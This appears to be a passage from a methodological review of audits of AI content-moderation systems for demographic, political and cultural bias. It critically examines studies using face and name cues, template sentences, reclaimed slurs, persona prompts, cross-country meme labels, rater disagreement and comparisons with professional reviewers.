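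The change in ratings could be correct if Black readers did find those comments more offensive. To check, Kamruzzaman and Kim compared the models' ratings with those of real annotators from each group. They used a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which treats a one-step difference on the five-point scale as a small error and a four-step difference as a complete one. Telling the model the annotator's race and gender rarely improved agreement and sometimes reduced it. The models changed their ratings without getting better at predicting what people in those groups thought, which is good evidence that they were relying on stereotypes.

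The smaller effect of faces has at least one uninteresting explanation, which is that models sometimes misread them. When Kamruzzaman and Kim asked the models to name each person's race, they got these accuracies:

| | Asian | Black | Latin | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 90% | 79% | 13% | 98% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 100% | 76% | 7% | 90% |
| Gemma 3 | 96% | 99% | 32% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 99% | 98% | 32% | 94% |

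The researchers left Latin faces out of the main comparison for this reason. LLaVA and Llama also misidentified more than a fifth of the Black faces, which would make their racial gaps look smaller with photographs than with labels. Gemma identified nearly all of them, so misidentified faces can't explain why its gaps shrank too. A written label may draw more attention to race than a face does, especially when the prompt describes the reader only by race and gender.

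Most of the differences the researchers discuss are statistically significant, but with this much data even small differences can be. Each model produced about 150,000 ratings per racial group for each task. One of the largest test statistics they report is for Gemma's use of "not polite at all" with Asian and Black labels (χ² = 2,205). If the test covered all 300,000 ratings for those two groups, this corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.09 between the label and the answer. The written prompts were also less varied than the photographs. The researchers repeated each of the six labels 50 times to match the number of faces, and repeated answers to the same question are not independent evidence.

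These results are consistent with Davidson's finding that some models respond strongly to visual cues. He asked about the author of each post, and he paired a face with a name that only suggested the author's race, without ever stating it in words. Real profiles present people this way, so his test is the more realistic one for an audit of content moderation.

### Changing the person in the picture

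In Davidson's posts, the only photograph is the small profile picture. On a real platform, the post itself often contains pictures of people, and a model might judge the same swimsuit or gesture differently depending on who is pictured.

An auditor can test this with matched images that differ only in the person's gender, skin tone or dress. The scoring should use the pairs directly. If b is the number of pairs in which the model flags only the first version, c the number in which it flags only the second, and n the total number of pairs, then

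difference in flag rate = (b − c) / n

Suppose an auditor makes 500 pairs of images that show the same scene, once with a woman and once with a man. The model flags both versions of 60 pairs, only the woman's version of 35, only the man's version of 10, and neither version of the rest. It flags 19% of the pictures of women and 14% of the pictures of men, a difference of 5 points. The auditor should also report the 45 pairs with different verdicts, because if they had split evenly, the difference in flag rates would have been close to zero even though the person pictured still changed the verdict in 9% of pairs.

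Changing only one thing in a picture is difficult. Software that edits a man into a woman may also change the clothes, the pose or how much skin is visible, so people need to check the edited pictures. Some nudity policies set different rules for men's and women's chests. A model that follows such a policy will treat the two pictures differently, and the auditor should then criticize the policy, not the model.

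Other pairs keep the person the same and change the feature that makes the picture unsafe, as when Piao and colleagues edited images to turn weapons into cameras. The model should give the two pictures in these pairs different verdicts, but the same verdict when only the person changes. A model that ignored the image would pass every test of demographic bias but fail to detect the weapon, so using both kinds of pair prevents it from doing well.

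### Should a moderator consider the author's race?

One reason to consider who is posting is that the same word can be abusive from one person and friendly from another. Software that checks only the word tends to remove both uses, often deleting posts by the people the slur was coined to insult. The reclaimed spelling in Davidson's experiment is a common source of such mistakes in hate speech detection. *Harmful speech detection by language models exhibits gender-queer dialect bias* cites similar concerns that moderation too readily flags posts by transgender and non-binary people as toxic.

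Human labellers may also need to know who is speaking. Chance and Chang's audit of models on reclaimed slurs used annotations from people who had been told to assume that the author belonged to the group the slur targets. A model given the text without this assumption has a harder task than the annotators did.

However, the model has to guess the author's race from a face and a name, and the table of accuracies above shows that some models guess badly, at least for Latin people. A Black author with lighter skin or an unusual name might have a post removed that another Black author could keep. Someone with a cartoon profile picture would get no benefit, which would pressure people to show their faces to be treated fairly.

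Appearance is even less useful for other reclaimed slurs. A gay man's profile picture doesn't show that he is gay, and guessing his sexual orientation from it would be worse than not knowing. A model that relied on faces could therefore recognise the reclaimed use of a racist slur but not of a homophobic one.

Hostile users could also exploit the rule by putting a generated face on a new account and then using racist slurs freely. Davidson used generated faces because earlier research had found that people can't distinguish them from real ones.

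The strongest objection, given the experiments, is that a model may also use race where it is irrelevant. A platform might accept the 20-point difference on the reclaimed slur in the invented audit, but it has no reason to accept the 4-point difference on posts with no slur. Davidson's finding that demographic bias persisted after prompting suggests that platforms can't easily get the first difference without the second.

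The simulated posts probably make the author's identity seem more necessary than it is. Because each text had to work with every slur, it couldn't include much of what normally shows that a use is friendly, such as affection or the author's reference to their own community. The replies don't help either, since Davidson wrote none that object to the slur. That leaves the name and face among the few clues that could distinguish a reclaimed slur from an attack. In a real conversation, a model could often tell the difference from what people wrote.

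A sensible compromise would be for platforms to give the model the conversation and anything relevant that authors have said about themselves, but not their faces. If the meaning of a slur were still unclear, the post could go to a human reviewer. Platforms could then use a conjoint experiment to check that the author's apparent race did not affect decisions about posts without slurs. Platforms that included profile pictures would have more need of this check.

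## Text audits: target groups, reclaimed slurs and assigned viewpoints

Many of the models that check memes and photographs also check comments and captions, so an auditor can learn a lot about them from text alone. OpenAI's moderation API checks for hate and harassment only in text. Text is also much easier to control than a photograph, since an auditor can replace "Christians" with "atheists" in a sentence and change nothing else.

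### The same sentences about 125 groups

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, took this control about as far as it can go. They generated hostile sentences from a template with four parts:

- "All" or "Some"
- one of 125 groups, which the sentence names either neutrally or with a slur
- a hostile phrase, such as "are a plague on society"
- an optional ending that urges action, ranging from protest to extermination

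Adding one of 70 endings, or none, gives 2 × 125 × 54 × 71 = 958,500 sentences. (The paper reports 55 hostile phrases, but its total matches a count of 54.) Positive and neutral sentences brought the full set to about 1.3 million.

The researchers tested hostile sentences on seven systems: the moderation APIs of OpenAI and Mistral, four general models and Perspective API. They used the same 7,668 sentences for every group, changing only the group's name, so any difference in a system's average score between two groups must come from the name.

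Mistral's API gave the hostile sentences an average score of 0.94 out of 1, while Perspective gave them 0.51. That gap is hard to interpret because the scores measure different things. The two moderation APIs return a confidence score for whether a text breaks a rule. The general models rated severity from 1 to 10, where 5 meant "moderate hate speech", and GPT-4o's average of 0.57 corresponds to a rating of about 6. A model could give every sentence that rating and still flag them all. The moderation APIs also use different cut-offs. Mistral's flagged sentences that scored above 0.63 and OpenAI's flagged those above about 0.40, so only OpenAI's would flag a sentence that scored 0.5.

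Comparing two groups within one system avoids most of this problem.

| Average score for hostile sentences | Christians | "Woke people" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's API | 0.970 | 0.943 | 0.027 |
| OpenAI's API | 0.814 | 0.417 | 0.397 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.711 | 0.646 | 0.065 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.642 | 0.538 | 0.104 |
| GPT-4o | 0.588 | 0.464 | 0.124 |
| Perspective API | 0.588 | 0.508 | 0.080 |

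If a platform switched from Mistral's API to OpenAI's, the average score for attacks on Christians would fall by about 16%, but the score for the same attacks on "woke people" would fall by more than half. The larger drop may be partly due to OpenAI's policy, which defines hate by characteristics such as race and religion and classes hateful content about other groups as harassment.

Across all seven systems, average scores were highest for groups defined by sexual orientation (0.82), race (0.79) and gender (0.77), and lowest for groups defined by education (0.56), ideology (0.56) and special interests (0.50). Fasching and Lelkes treat this as uneven protection, but the same doubt applies here, because hate speech rules usually protect race and sexual orientation and rarely protect graduate students or opponents of vaccination. The 125 groups also include Nazis and racists, so the design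 counts "All racists are evil" as hate speech.

Templates also produce sentences that nobody would write, such as one telling all Lutherans to go back to where they came from. Because the researchers used every ending equally often, about 99% of the hostile sentences urge some action against the group. Many of these would break a platform's rules on violence whoever the target was. The study compared only hate speech scores, so a low score doesn't mean the system would have allowed the post.

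The wording of the prompt probably doesn't explain the disagreement between models. Fasching and Lelkes tried ten prompts, some of which defined hate speech, on 1,000 sentences, and each general model gave nearly the same answers whichever prompt it was given. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa, was above 0.9 within each model. A full platform policy that listed the protected groups might have made the models agree more.

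The researchers estimated the rating at which each general model started to flag sentences about each group. Claude's threshold for sentences with the most severe anti-Black slur was effectively zero, but this result is weaker than it looks because Claude's average score for those sentences was 1.0, so there were hardly any low ratings from which to estimate a threshold.

### Slurs in friendly sentences

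Some of the positive sentences had the form "All [slur] are great people". For anti-Black slurs, Claude's average scores ranged from 0.86 to 1.00, while OpenAI's API averaged between 0.02 and 0.14. Apparently, Claude treated the slur as hateful regardless of context, while OpenAI's API gave more weight to the compliment. Mistral Large often refused to rate sentences with slurs, so its averages may leave out the sentences it would have rated most hateful.

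It isn't obvious which system was right. Fasching and Lelkes call these sentences implicit hate speech, and they would offend many people if a stranger said them. But a member of the group might mean them warmly, and the template doesn't show who is speaking. Nobody labelled the sentences by hand, although according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, the researchers are now comparing the systems' results with human perceptions.

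The results for praise of hateful groups are similarly ambiguous. Mistral's API scored positive sentences about Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, and OpenAI's scored them 0.03. The study counts Mistral's scores as false positives, but a platform that bans praise for hate groups would want those sentences flagged.

Some systems have also been trained on sentences like these. According to OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers*, its training data included template sentences with a slot for either a demographic group or an object such as a "black blanket". Such training could make a system perform better on templates than on ordinary posts.

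### Disagreement on text that people wrote

Real comments are therefore an important check. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial APIs in 2024 on four existing datasets, each half hateful and half not. The table covers two human-written datasets: Civil Comments, whose comments are long and mostly explicit, and SBIC, which focuses on stereotypes and implied insults.

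| False positive rate / hateful text missed | Civil Comments | SBIC |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8% / 8% | 13% / 25% |
| Google Natural Language | 58% / 2% | 50% / 22% |
| OpenAI | 17% / 26% | 9% / 53% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20% / 28% | 32% / 42% |
| Perspective API | 3% / 21% | 22% / 55% |

The commercial systems also disagree on real text. On Civil Comments, Google's API flagged more than half of the harmless comments, while Perspective flagged 3%. These should have been fairly easy cases, since the researchers kept only comments on which every labeller had agreed. A different threshold would not fix the problem, because Google's AUC was 0.67 and Perspective's was 0.97.

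Hartmann and colleagues also swapped the identity word in a sentence, leaving the rest unchanged, and measured how much the score changed. They concluded that the APIs often rely on words such as "black" to predict hate, and that the APIs over-flag reclaimed slurs and replies that argue against hatred.

### An audit of reclaimed slurs

A sentence template leaves out the friendship or shared history that can make a slur affectionate. For their November 2026 audit, Chance and Chang instead used 300 existing texts: 100 with the n-word, 100 with a homophobic slur and 100 with a sexist one. The texts and labels come from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), for which six to nine people from the relevant community labeled the texts for each slur. About half of the texts are tweets. Most of the others aren't ordinary posts, because they come from DynaHate, a dataset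 of texts written to fool hate speech detectors.

The audit has five layers:

- The policy layer examines where reclaimed language falls under each system's written rules.
- The decision layer compares each system's labels with those of the annotators.
- The reasoning layer looks at how models justify their labels.
- The disparity layer compares results across the three slurs.
- The steering layer tests what happens when the researchers add definitions to the prompt.

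Chance and Chang paired four moderation systems (omni-moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard) with four general models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildLlama). All eight are well behind the best models of late 2026.

The written policies mostly leave open whether a reclaimed slur is a violation. Llama Guard's hate category covers content that demeans or dehumanises people, which a friendly use of a slur doesn't do. ShieldGemma's policy lists racial slurs as violations but permits positive references to a protected group, so a reclaimed slur could fall under either rule.

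ShieldGemma beat the general model it was built on, but WildGuard did worse than its general counterpart, so neither kind of system was reliably better. Over all three slurs, kappa between each system and the annotators' majority label was between −0.10 and 0.30. The table shows the results for each slur and how much the annotators agreed with one another.

| | N-word | Homophobic slur | Sexist slur |
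|---|---|---|---|
| Systems' agreement with annotators (kappa) | At or below 0, except Llama 3.1 (0.04) | Above 0 for some model families, below 0 for others | Highest of the three |
| Annotators' agreement on "reclaimed or not" (alpha) | −0.03 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

Chance and Chang conclude that every system fails most on language reclaimed within Black communities. This is hard to establish from their scores because, as the second row shows, the annotators agreed about the n-word no more often than they would have by chance. A majority vote among them is therefore close to arbitrary, and even someone who understood every text perfectly might have a kappa near zero when measured against it.

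The earlier study gives better evidence of a disparity, but only for Perspective. Chance and colleagues asked annotators whether they would want each text reported as hate speech if its author belonged to the group, and again if the author did not. They measured the average gap between Perspective's score and the share of annotators who said yes. For the n-word, the gap was 0.42 when annotators assumed the author was Black and 0.14 when they assumed the author wasn't. For the homophobic slur, the two gaps were almost equal. Perspective evidently scored texts with the n-word much as annotators did when they assumed the author wasn't Black. Newer models can do better when they know more about the author. In Davidson's simulated posts, GPT-4o took the author's race into account when judging a reclaimed slur.

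### Problems with the method

The reference labels have another flaw. Annotators could label a use as "pride" reclamation, "insular" reclamation (camaraderie within the group) or neither, and Chance and Chang counted "neither" as derogatory. But some texts used the homophobic slur in its British sense of a cigarette, and others used the sexist one to mean a dog. A model that correctly classified these uses as not derogatory could be marked wrong. The annotators also answered a separate question about whether each use was derogatory, and agreed with each other more often on that question, so those answers would have made better labels.

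The systems also answered different questions. The general models had to choose between "reclaimed" and "derogatory", while Llama Guard judged whether a text was safe and WildGuard judged whether it was a harmful request to a chatbot. The researchers then counted "unsafe" and "harmful" as "derogatory", although the labels mean different things. Someone can insult a friend without breaking a hate speech rule, and a text that celebrates a reclaimed slur can still break a rule on sexual content.

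The results for omni-moderation are the most doubtful. Chance and Chang report that it labelled each use and wrote an explanation, through what they call its "integrated configuration". But OpenAI documents its output as flags and scores, with no field for an explanation. The researchers' prompt also demanded structured outputs, which OpenAI's page for the model lists as unsupported. OpenAI offers a setup in which another model writes text and omni-moderation scores it. If the researchers used that, the explanations came from the other model. The results for omni-moderation and GPT-4o are similar, which would make sense if the audit had in effect tested GPT-4o twice.

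These problems make the ranking of the eight systems unreliable, but several simpler findings still hold. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every other use as harmful, so it would be useless for this purpose however the researchers translated its output. Llama Guard often flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the homophobic slur, almost always under its hate category, so its "unsafe" label did mean hateful. Omni-moderation's raw scores don't depend on the disputed explanations. It often gave reclaimed uses high scores for harassment or hate, but gave many derogatory uses of the sexist slur a hate score near zero.

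### What added definitions changed

In the steering layer, the general models received definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 improved, while Llama 3.1 and WildLlama got worse. Unlike the first prompt, the new one also told the models to assume that the author belonged to the community. Any improvement could therefore come from this assumption instead of the definitions, and it would have been easy to test the two separately.

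The researchers added a statement to ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its F1 for finding reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, mostly because the model became more lenient toward both reclaimed and derogatory uses. The average probability it assigned to a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the two fell almost equally (0.15 and 0.13), and for the sexist slur, the probability fell more for derogatory uses.

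Leniency pays in this test because about 59% of the texts are reclaimed uses. A system that called every text reclaimed would have a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 1, so

F1 = 2 × 0.59 × 1 / (0.59 + 1) ≈ 0.74

That beats ShieldGemma's improved score, but it would miss every attack. An auditor testing a rule that protects reclaimed speech should therefore also report how many attacks the system misses.

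The definitions had a clearer effect on the explanations. Before the change, models often justified a friendly reading of the sexist slur by describing the text as playful or affectionate. Afterwards, they used the prompt's words "identity", "pride" and "camaraderie" for all three slurs. The models also had to pick the context of each use from eight options, such as quotation or sarcasm. With definitions of these options, Gemma 2's accuracy rose from 25% to 41%, but WildLlama's fell from 28% to 5% because it kept choosing the same three options.

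### Assigning a political viewpoint

A prompt can also tell a model whose judgment to imitate. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) tested this with six open models at the University of Queensland. Three of the models could read images and judged 458 items from the Hateful Memes dataset. The other three judged 10,000 texts.

The researchers first had each model answer a 62-question political test 200,000 times, each time as a different invented person, or persona. They then selected 100 personas from each extreme corner of the test's two scales, which run from left to right and from authoritarian to libertarian. Because the selection depends on the model's answers, some of the persona descriptions aren't political. One sample persona from the libertarian left is a sports fan who doesn't follow college basketball.

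These are the meme results for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the strongest of the three vision models.

| Persona | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian right | 71.1% | 66.5% | 72.0% |
| Authoritarian left | 70.9% | 66.5% | 71.2% |
| Libertarian right | 71.4% | 68.1% | 68.3% |
| Libertarian left | 70.4% | 64.4% | 76.3% |

Accuracy barely changed, but recall varied by 8 points, or about 16 memes. The libertarian left personas caught more hateful memes but also wrongly flagged more harmless ones. Civelli and colleagues describe left-leaning personas as quicker to flag content, but the authoritarian left personas here don't fit that description. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy, however, fell from 64% without a persona to 57% with one, and it caught fewer than a tenth of the hateful memes.

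The strongest partisan effects came from a separate text-only test of 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups. All the posts had a reference label of hateful. The table gives the share that Llama 3.1 70B flagged.

| Target of the post | Left-wing personas | Right-wing personas |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 70% | 51% |
| Democrats | 65% | 49% |
| Republicans | 56% | 68% |
| Right-wingers | 63% | 76% |

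Personas on each political side flagged more attacks against their own side. The exception was the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose left-wing personas flagged more posts against every target. The test had no harmless posts, so it can't show whether personas that flagged more posts also raised more false alarms.

The University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026) presents the study as evidence that models risk leaning towards certain perspectives. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because the prompt told each model to reflect the persona's "likely values, biases, worldview and sensitivity level" and decide whether that person would consider the post hate speech. A model that gave partisan answers was following its instructions, and no platform would write such a prompt for neutral moderation.

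The results matter more for services that let users or communities set their own moderation style, because a short description of a person could change which attacks get through. To test an ordinary moderation system for a political lean, an auditor should leave out the persona, use the platform's actual policy prompt, and swap "Democrats" and "Republicans" in otherwise identical posts.

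## Comparing models with human judges

An audit's scores depend on who provides the reference labels. For ModerationBench, Majumdar and colleagues had two team members label every post, while Davidson compared models with 1,854 people in the United States. A model could closely match either group's judgements and still disagree with most people in India, or with a minority group in the US.

### The same memes in five countries

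Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2025), in *Multi3Hate*, measured how much hate speech labels depend on the labeller's country. They took 300 English memes from a meme-making website and translated the captions into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin. Native speakers corrected the translations, and the researchers put the new captions on the same pictures. At least five people from each of the US, Germany, Mexico, India and China then labelled each meme in their own language, using a United Nations definition of hate speech. A majority vote decided each country's label for each meme.

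American annotators called 51% of the memes hateful, and Chinese annotators called 63% hateful. Pairs of countries gave the same label to 74% of memes on average, ranging from 67% for the US and India to 78% for the US and Germany. All five countries agreed on only 44%. One meme, captioned "just in time for new year in cologne", counted as hate speech only in Germany, where reports of mass sexual assaults in Cologne on New Year's Eve 2015 had set off a dispute over refugees.

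Some of this disagreement would arise between any two small panels. When Bui and colleagues drew two random groups of five annotators from all the countries combined, the groups' labels matched on about 79% of memes. The average pair of countries matched only 5 percentage points less often. But the gap between the US and India is much larger than chance would explain. Seven people with ties to both countries explained why the labels differed. About 85% of their reasons concerned matters such as social norms, history or sensitivity about minorities, and only 5% were language errors.

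The researchers then tested five large models, all now outdated. The table shows how often each model's answers on the English memes matched each country's labels.

| | US | Germany | Mexico | India | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.8% | 72.2% | 69.2% | 63.1% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70.9% | 69.7% | 68.6% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 71.5% | 62.3% | 65.5% | 59.1% | 58.9% |
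| LLaVA OneVision 73B | 71.2% | 69.1% | 69.3% | 64.3% | 66.2% |
| InternVL2 76B | 60.1% | 55.1% | 58.2% | 53.8% | 52.5% |

Every model was closest to the American labels, including Qwen2-VL and InternVL2, which Chinese developers built. Across all the meme languages and input formats, the American labels were the best match in 42 of 50 cases. German annotators matched the American labels on 78% of memes, and GPT-4o matched them almost as often.

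Some of this apparent American bias could come from models flagging too little. A model that flagged nothing would score 49% on the American labels but 37% on the Chinese ones. Reporting recall and the false positive rate for each country would show how much of the gap comes from underflagging.

Changing the prompt did not help much. On Hindi memes, GPT-4o matched the Indian labels 63.9% of the time with an English prompt and 64.9% with a Hindi one. Telling it that the country was India lowered the figure to 61.2%. With a Hindi prompt, Qwen2-VL improved by 5 points on the Indian labels but also by 6 points on the German labels, so it was probably better at the task in Hindi. When the prompt was in a country's language, neither model's agreement with that country's labels changed by a statistically significant amount.

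A later study, *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), collected existing meme datasets in six languages. Most of the memes originated in the language tested, although Bui and colleagues describe the German dataset as a translation of English memes. Wang and colleagues recommend prompting in the local language, but their results are mixed. Without examples, a local-language prompt lowered GPT-4o mini's average F1 from 0.62 to 0.55 but raised that of InstructBLIP, a much weaker model, from 0.31 to 0.39. Adding one example per label, chosen by native speakers, raised GPT-4o mini's average to 0.66.

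Their evidence against translating captions into English first is stronger, because translation lowered every model's scores. In one Arabic meme, someone complains to a partner in words that literally translate as "You made me hate girls". Arabic speakers would take this as harmless exaggeration, but in English it resembles hatred of women.

People in different places may recognise harms that no standard list includes. In *Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026), some participants in Nigeria flagged a generated picture of a cat's eye because they associated cats with witchcraft.

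### How a majority vote can hide a group's objection

Country labels are still majority votes, so they can hide disagreement within a country. In an invented example, ten people label 1,000 posts, and two of them belong to a minority group. All ten call 100 posts harmful. Another 60 posts contain a phrase that both minority raters recognise as an insult and the other eight consider harmless. Nobody objects to the remaining 840. The majority vote labels the 60 posts harmless, the same label it gives the 840 that nobody objected to.

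Suppose a model flags 95 of the 100 posts that all the human judges called harmful, 5 of the 840 they all called harmless, and none of the 60 they disagreed on.

| Invented example | Scored against the majority | Scored against the minority raters |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 100 | 160 |
| Correct flags | 95 | 95 |
| Missed harmful posts | 5 | 65 |
| False flags | 5 | 5 |
| Recall | 95% | 59% |
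| F1 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 93% |

An auditor who published only the first column would rate this model as excellent, although it misses two-fifths of what the minority raters find harmful. The auditor can report the second column only if they have kept each rater's answers and know which group that rater belongs to.

### Image ratings from 30 demographic groups

For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited raters so that such patterns would be visible. Their dataset, DIVE, comes mostly from Google DeepMind and has 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with the prompt that produced it. The 637 raters came from 30 groups of similar size, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. Raters from between 20 and 30 of these groups scored each image for how harmful they found it and how harmful they thought others would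 find it.

Agreement was low (0.24 on a scale like kappa), partly because the researchers had chosen images that split an earlier set of raters. The average differences between groups were modest. A Black rater had a 57% chance of giving a higher harm score than a white rater, and a woman had a 55% chance of giving a higher score than a man, where 50% would mean no difference.

Modest differences can still change verdicts. The researchers simulated panels of five raters and found that South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 images for bias that panels of everyone else would probably have passed, or about 6% of the 450 images in the bias category. They then divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with outsiders, so a ratio above 1 means members share a distinct view. The ratio was about 1.4 for the youngest Black raters and 1.3 for Black millennials, but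 close to 1 for women as a whole. An auditor who grouped raters only by gender would therefore miss the most distinctive views.

LLaVAGuard, ShieldGemma and a set of raters trained in safety policy all passed 307 of the 450 biased images that the DIVE raters considered harmful. But the trained raters applied written guidelines, while the DIVE raters gave their own opinions. An image can rest on an offensive stereotype without breaking those guidelines, so some of these misses are disagreements with the policy. An earlier study from the same line of work, *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), also found disagreement in the other direction, with experts flagging some violent images that the wider pool considered safe.

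Asking a model to rate images as a member of a particular group is a poor substitute for asking the group. When Rastogi and colleagues asked a small Gemma model to do this, the correlation between its ratings and those of the groups rose from 0.02 to 0.23, which is still weak, and the gain was similar for every group. The gain would show that the model had learned something about a group only if the right description raised the correlation more than a wrong one.

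Demographic groups also predict individual judgments poorly. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 Americans each rated the same 150 text requests to a chatbot. Demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the researchers included combinations of traits. Without examples, GPT-4.1's average error in predicting a person's ratings was 26 points on a 100-point scale. The error fell to 20 when the model was given 100 of that person's earlier ratings, but only to 25 when it was given everybody's average ratings. This suggests that a person's past decisions predict their views much better than their age or ethnicity does, although the study used chatbot requests rather than social media posts.

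### Predicting the spread of opinion

Another way to preserve disagreement is to score a model on how well it predicts the share of people who would object. In *Rethinking Ground Truth*, Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025) tried this on 300 posts that TikTok had removed, all about a 2024 state election in Saxony, Germany. People answered five yes-or-no questions about each post. They agreed well on whether a post was political (alpha 0.81) but much less on whether it was intolerant (0.48) or meant mainly to entertain (0.55).

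For questions with high agreement, the researchers compared the model's majority answer over five runs with the human majority. For the others, they used the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − hᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the share of the model's five runs that answered yes for post i, hᵢ is the share of people who did, and N is the number of posts. A lower score is better. If three out of five people call a post intolerant and the model does so in all five runs, the model matches the majority label, but its overconfidence adds (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 to the sum.

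| | Political (F1, higher is better) | Intolerant (Brier, lower is better) | Entertaining (Brier, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

Ruiz and colleagues emphasise that bigger models were not reliably better at matching divided opinion. On intolerance, the middle-sized model did best in both families. A system that answered "50%" for every post would have a Brier score of at most 0.25, where lower is better. Two of the Gemma models did worse than that on intolerance, and all six models did worse on entertainment.

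The study can't show that models reproduce the majority view better than the spread of human judgments, because it measured the two on different questions. Judging whether a post is political is probably easier than judging whether it is intolerant, for models as well as people, and that could explain the difference. Scoring every question both ways would have separated the two explanations. The five runs are also a rough measure of the spread, since they capture random variation in a model's answers rather than its predictions of how different people would judge a post.

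It would be better to ask models directly how they expect human judges to split. EXIST, a contest for systems that detect sexism, does this for memes, according to *BioSentinel at EXIST 2026* (2026). The split matters because people often disagree about whether a meme is sexist. *Human-Centered Multimodal Fusion for Sexism Detection in Memes* (2026) reports a kappa of only 0.28, which indicates weak agreement, among the six people who labelled each meme in the previous year's set.

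Accounting for disagreement among human judges does not always change which system scores higher. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared hate speech classifiers trained on people's labels with ones trained on a language model's labels, using German text from TikTok. Three of the four classifiers did better when trained on the language model's labels, whether the researchers scored them against majority votes or against estimates that took disagreement into account.

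A score based on the spread can also miss a minority's objection. In the invented example, a fifth of the raters object to each of the 60 disputed posts. A model that is certain these posts are harmless adds only 0.2² = 0.04 to its error score for each one, or 2.4 in total, while its ten ordinary mistakes add 10. So the auditor still needs a separate score for each group.

### Models against professional reviewers

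Judgements vary less when trained staff answer narrow factual questions. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with professional reviewers on brand safety, which means keeping advertisements away from videos the advertiser wants to avoid. The researchers work for Zefr, which sells brand-safety services, so they have a commercial interest in cheaper review.

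The comparison used 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram in a dozen languages. A third were used to test for drugs, alcohol and tobacco, a third for death, injury and military conflict, and a third for children's content. The models answered questions such as whether a video featured alcohol. In the text-only version, they received the written text and a transcript of the speech. The multimodal version added pictures, and the Gemini models received the video itself. Reviewers and models considered only the first minute of each video. Precision, recall and cost in the table are for the multimodal version.

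| | Text-only F1 | Multimodal F1 | Precision | Recall | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.83 | $419 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.85 | $25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.96 | $28 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.98 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.95 | $28 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.86 | $459 |
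| Professional reviewers | n/a | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | $974 |

Pictures helped the Gemini models most on death, injury and conflict, where Gemini 2.0 Flash's score rose from 0.79 to 0.91. They made little difference in other categories, probably because 89% of the risky videos conveyed the risk in more than one way, such as in both speech and picture.

The models look closer to human performance on F1 scores than on error rates. More than half of the videos were risky, so flagging everything would have given an F1 score of about 0.71. The published figures imply that Gemini 2.0 Flash wrongly flagged about 23% of the safe videos, compared with about 2% for the reviewers. GPT-4o wrongly flagged only 7% of the safe videos but missed 36% of those showing death, injury or conflict. The models also made some crude mistakes, with all six classifying a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug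 content and two doing the same with a lawn-care video titled "grass dealer".

The reviewers' 0.98 is probably too high, though. A senior colleague checked a sample of their decisions, so the score measures how rarely that person overruled them. An independent reviewer who hadn't seen the first decision might have disagreed more often. All the models are several generations old, and newer ones may well have narrowed the gap.

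Even allowing for these doubts, models cost much less than human reviewers. Human review cost about 65 cents per video and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite about 2 cents. A platform's own model can be cheaper still. *UNIVID* (2026) puts the cost of moderating a million videos at $3,444 to $4,830 with commercial models and $180 with a video platform's own fine-tuned model.

Because human review costs so much more than a model, it makes sense to pay people only for the cases the model is likely to get wrong. Zefr staff and academic colleagues tested this plan on the same videos in *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026). They trained a small program to predict the model's mistakes from signs of uncertainty in its output. The model could also answer that the evidence was unclear, which would send the video to a senior reviewer, or that the policy didn't cover the case, which would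 send it to the people who write the rules. The distinction is useful because a more careful reviewer can't fix a gap in the policy.

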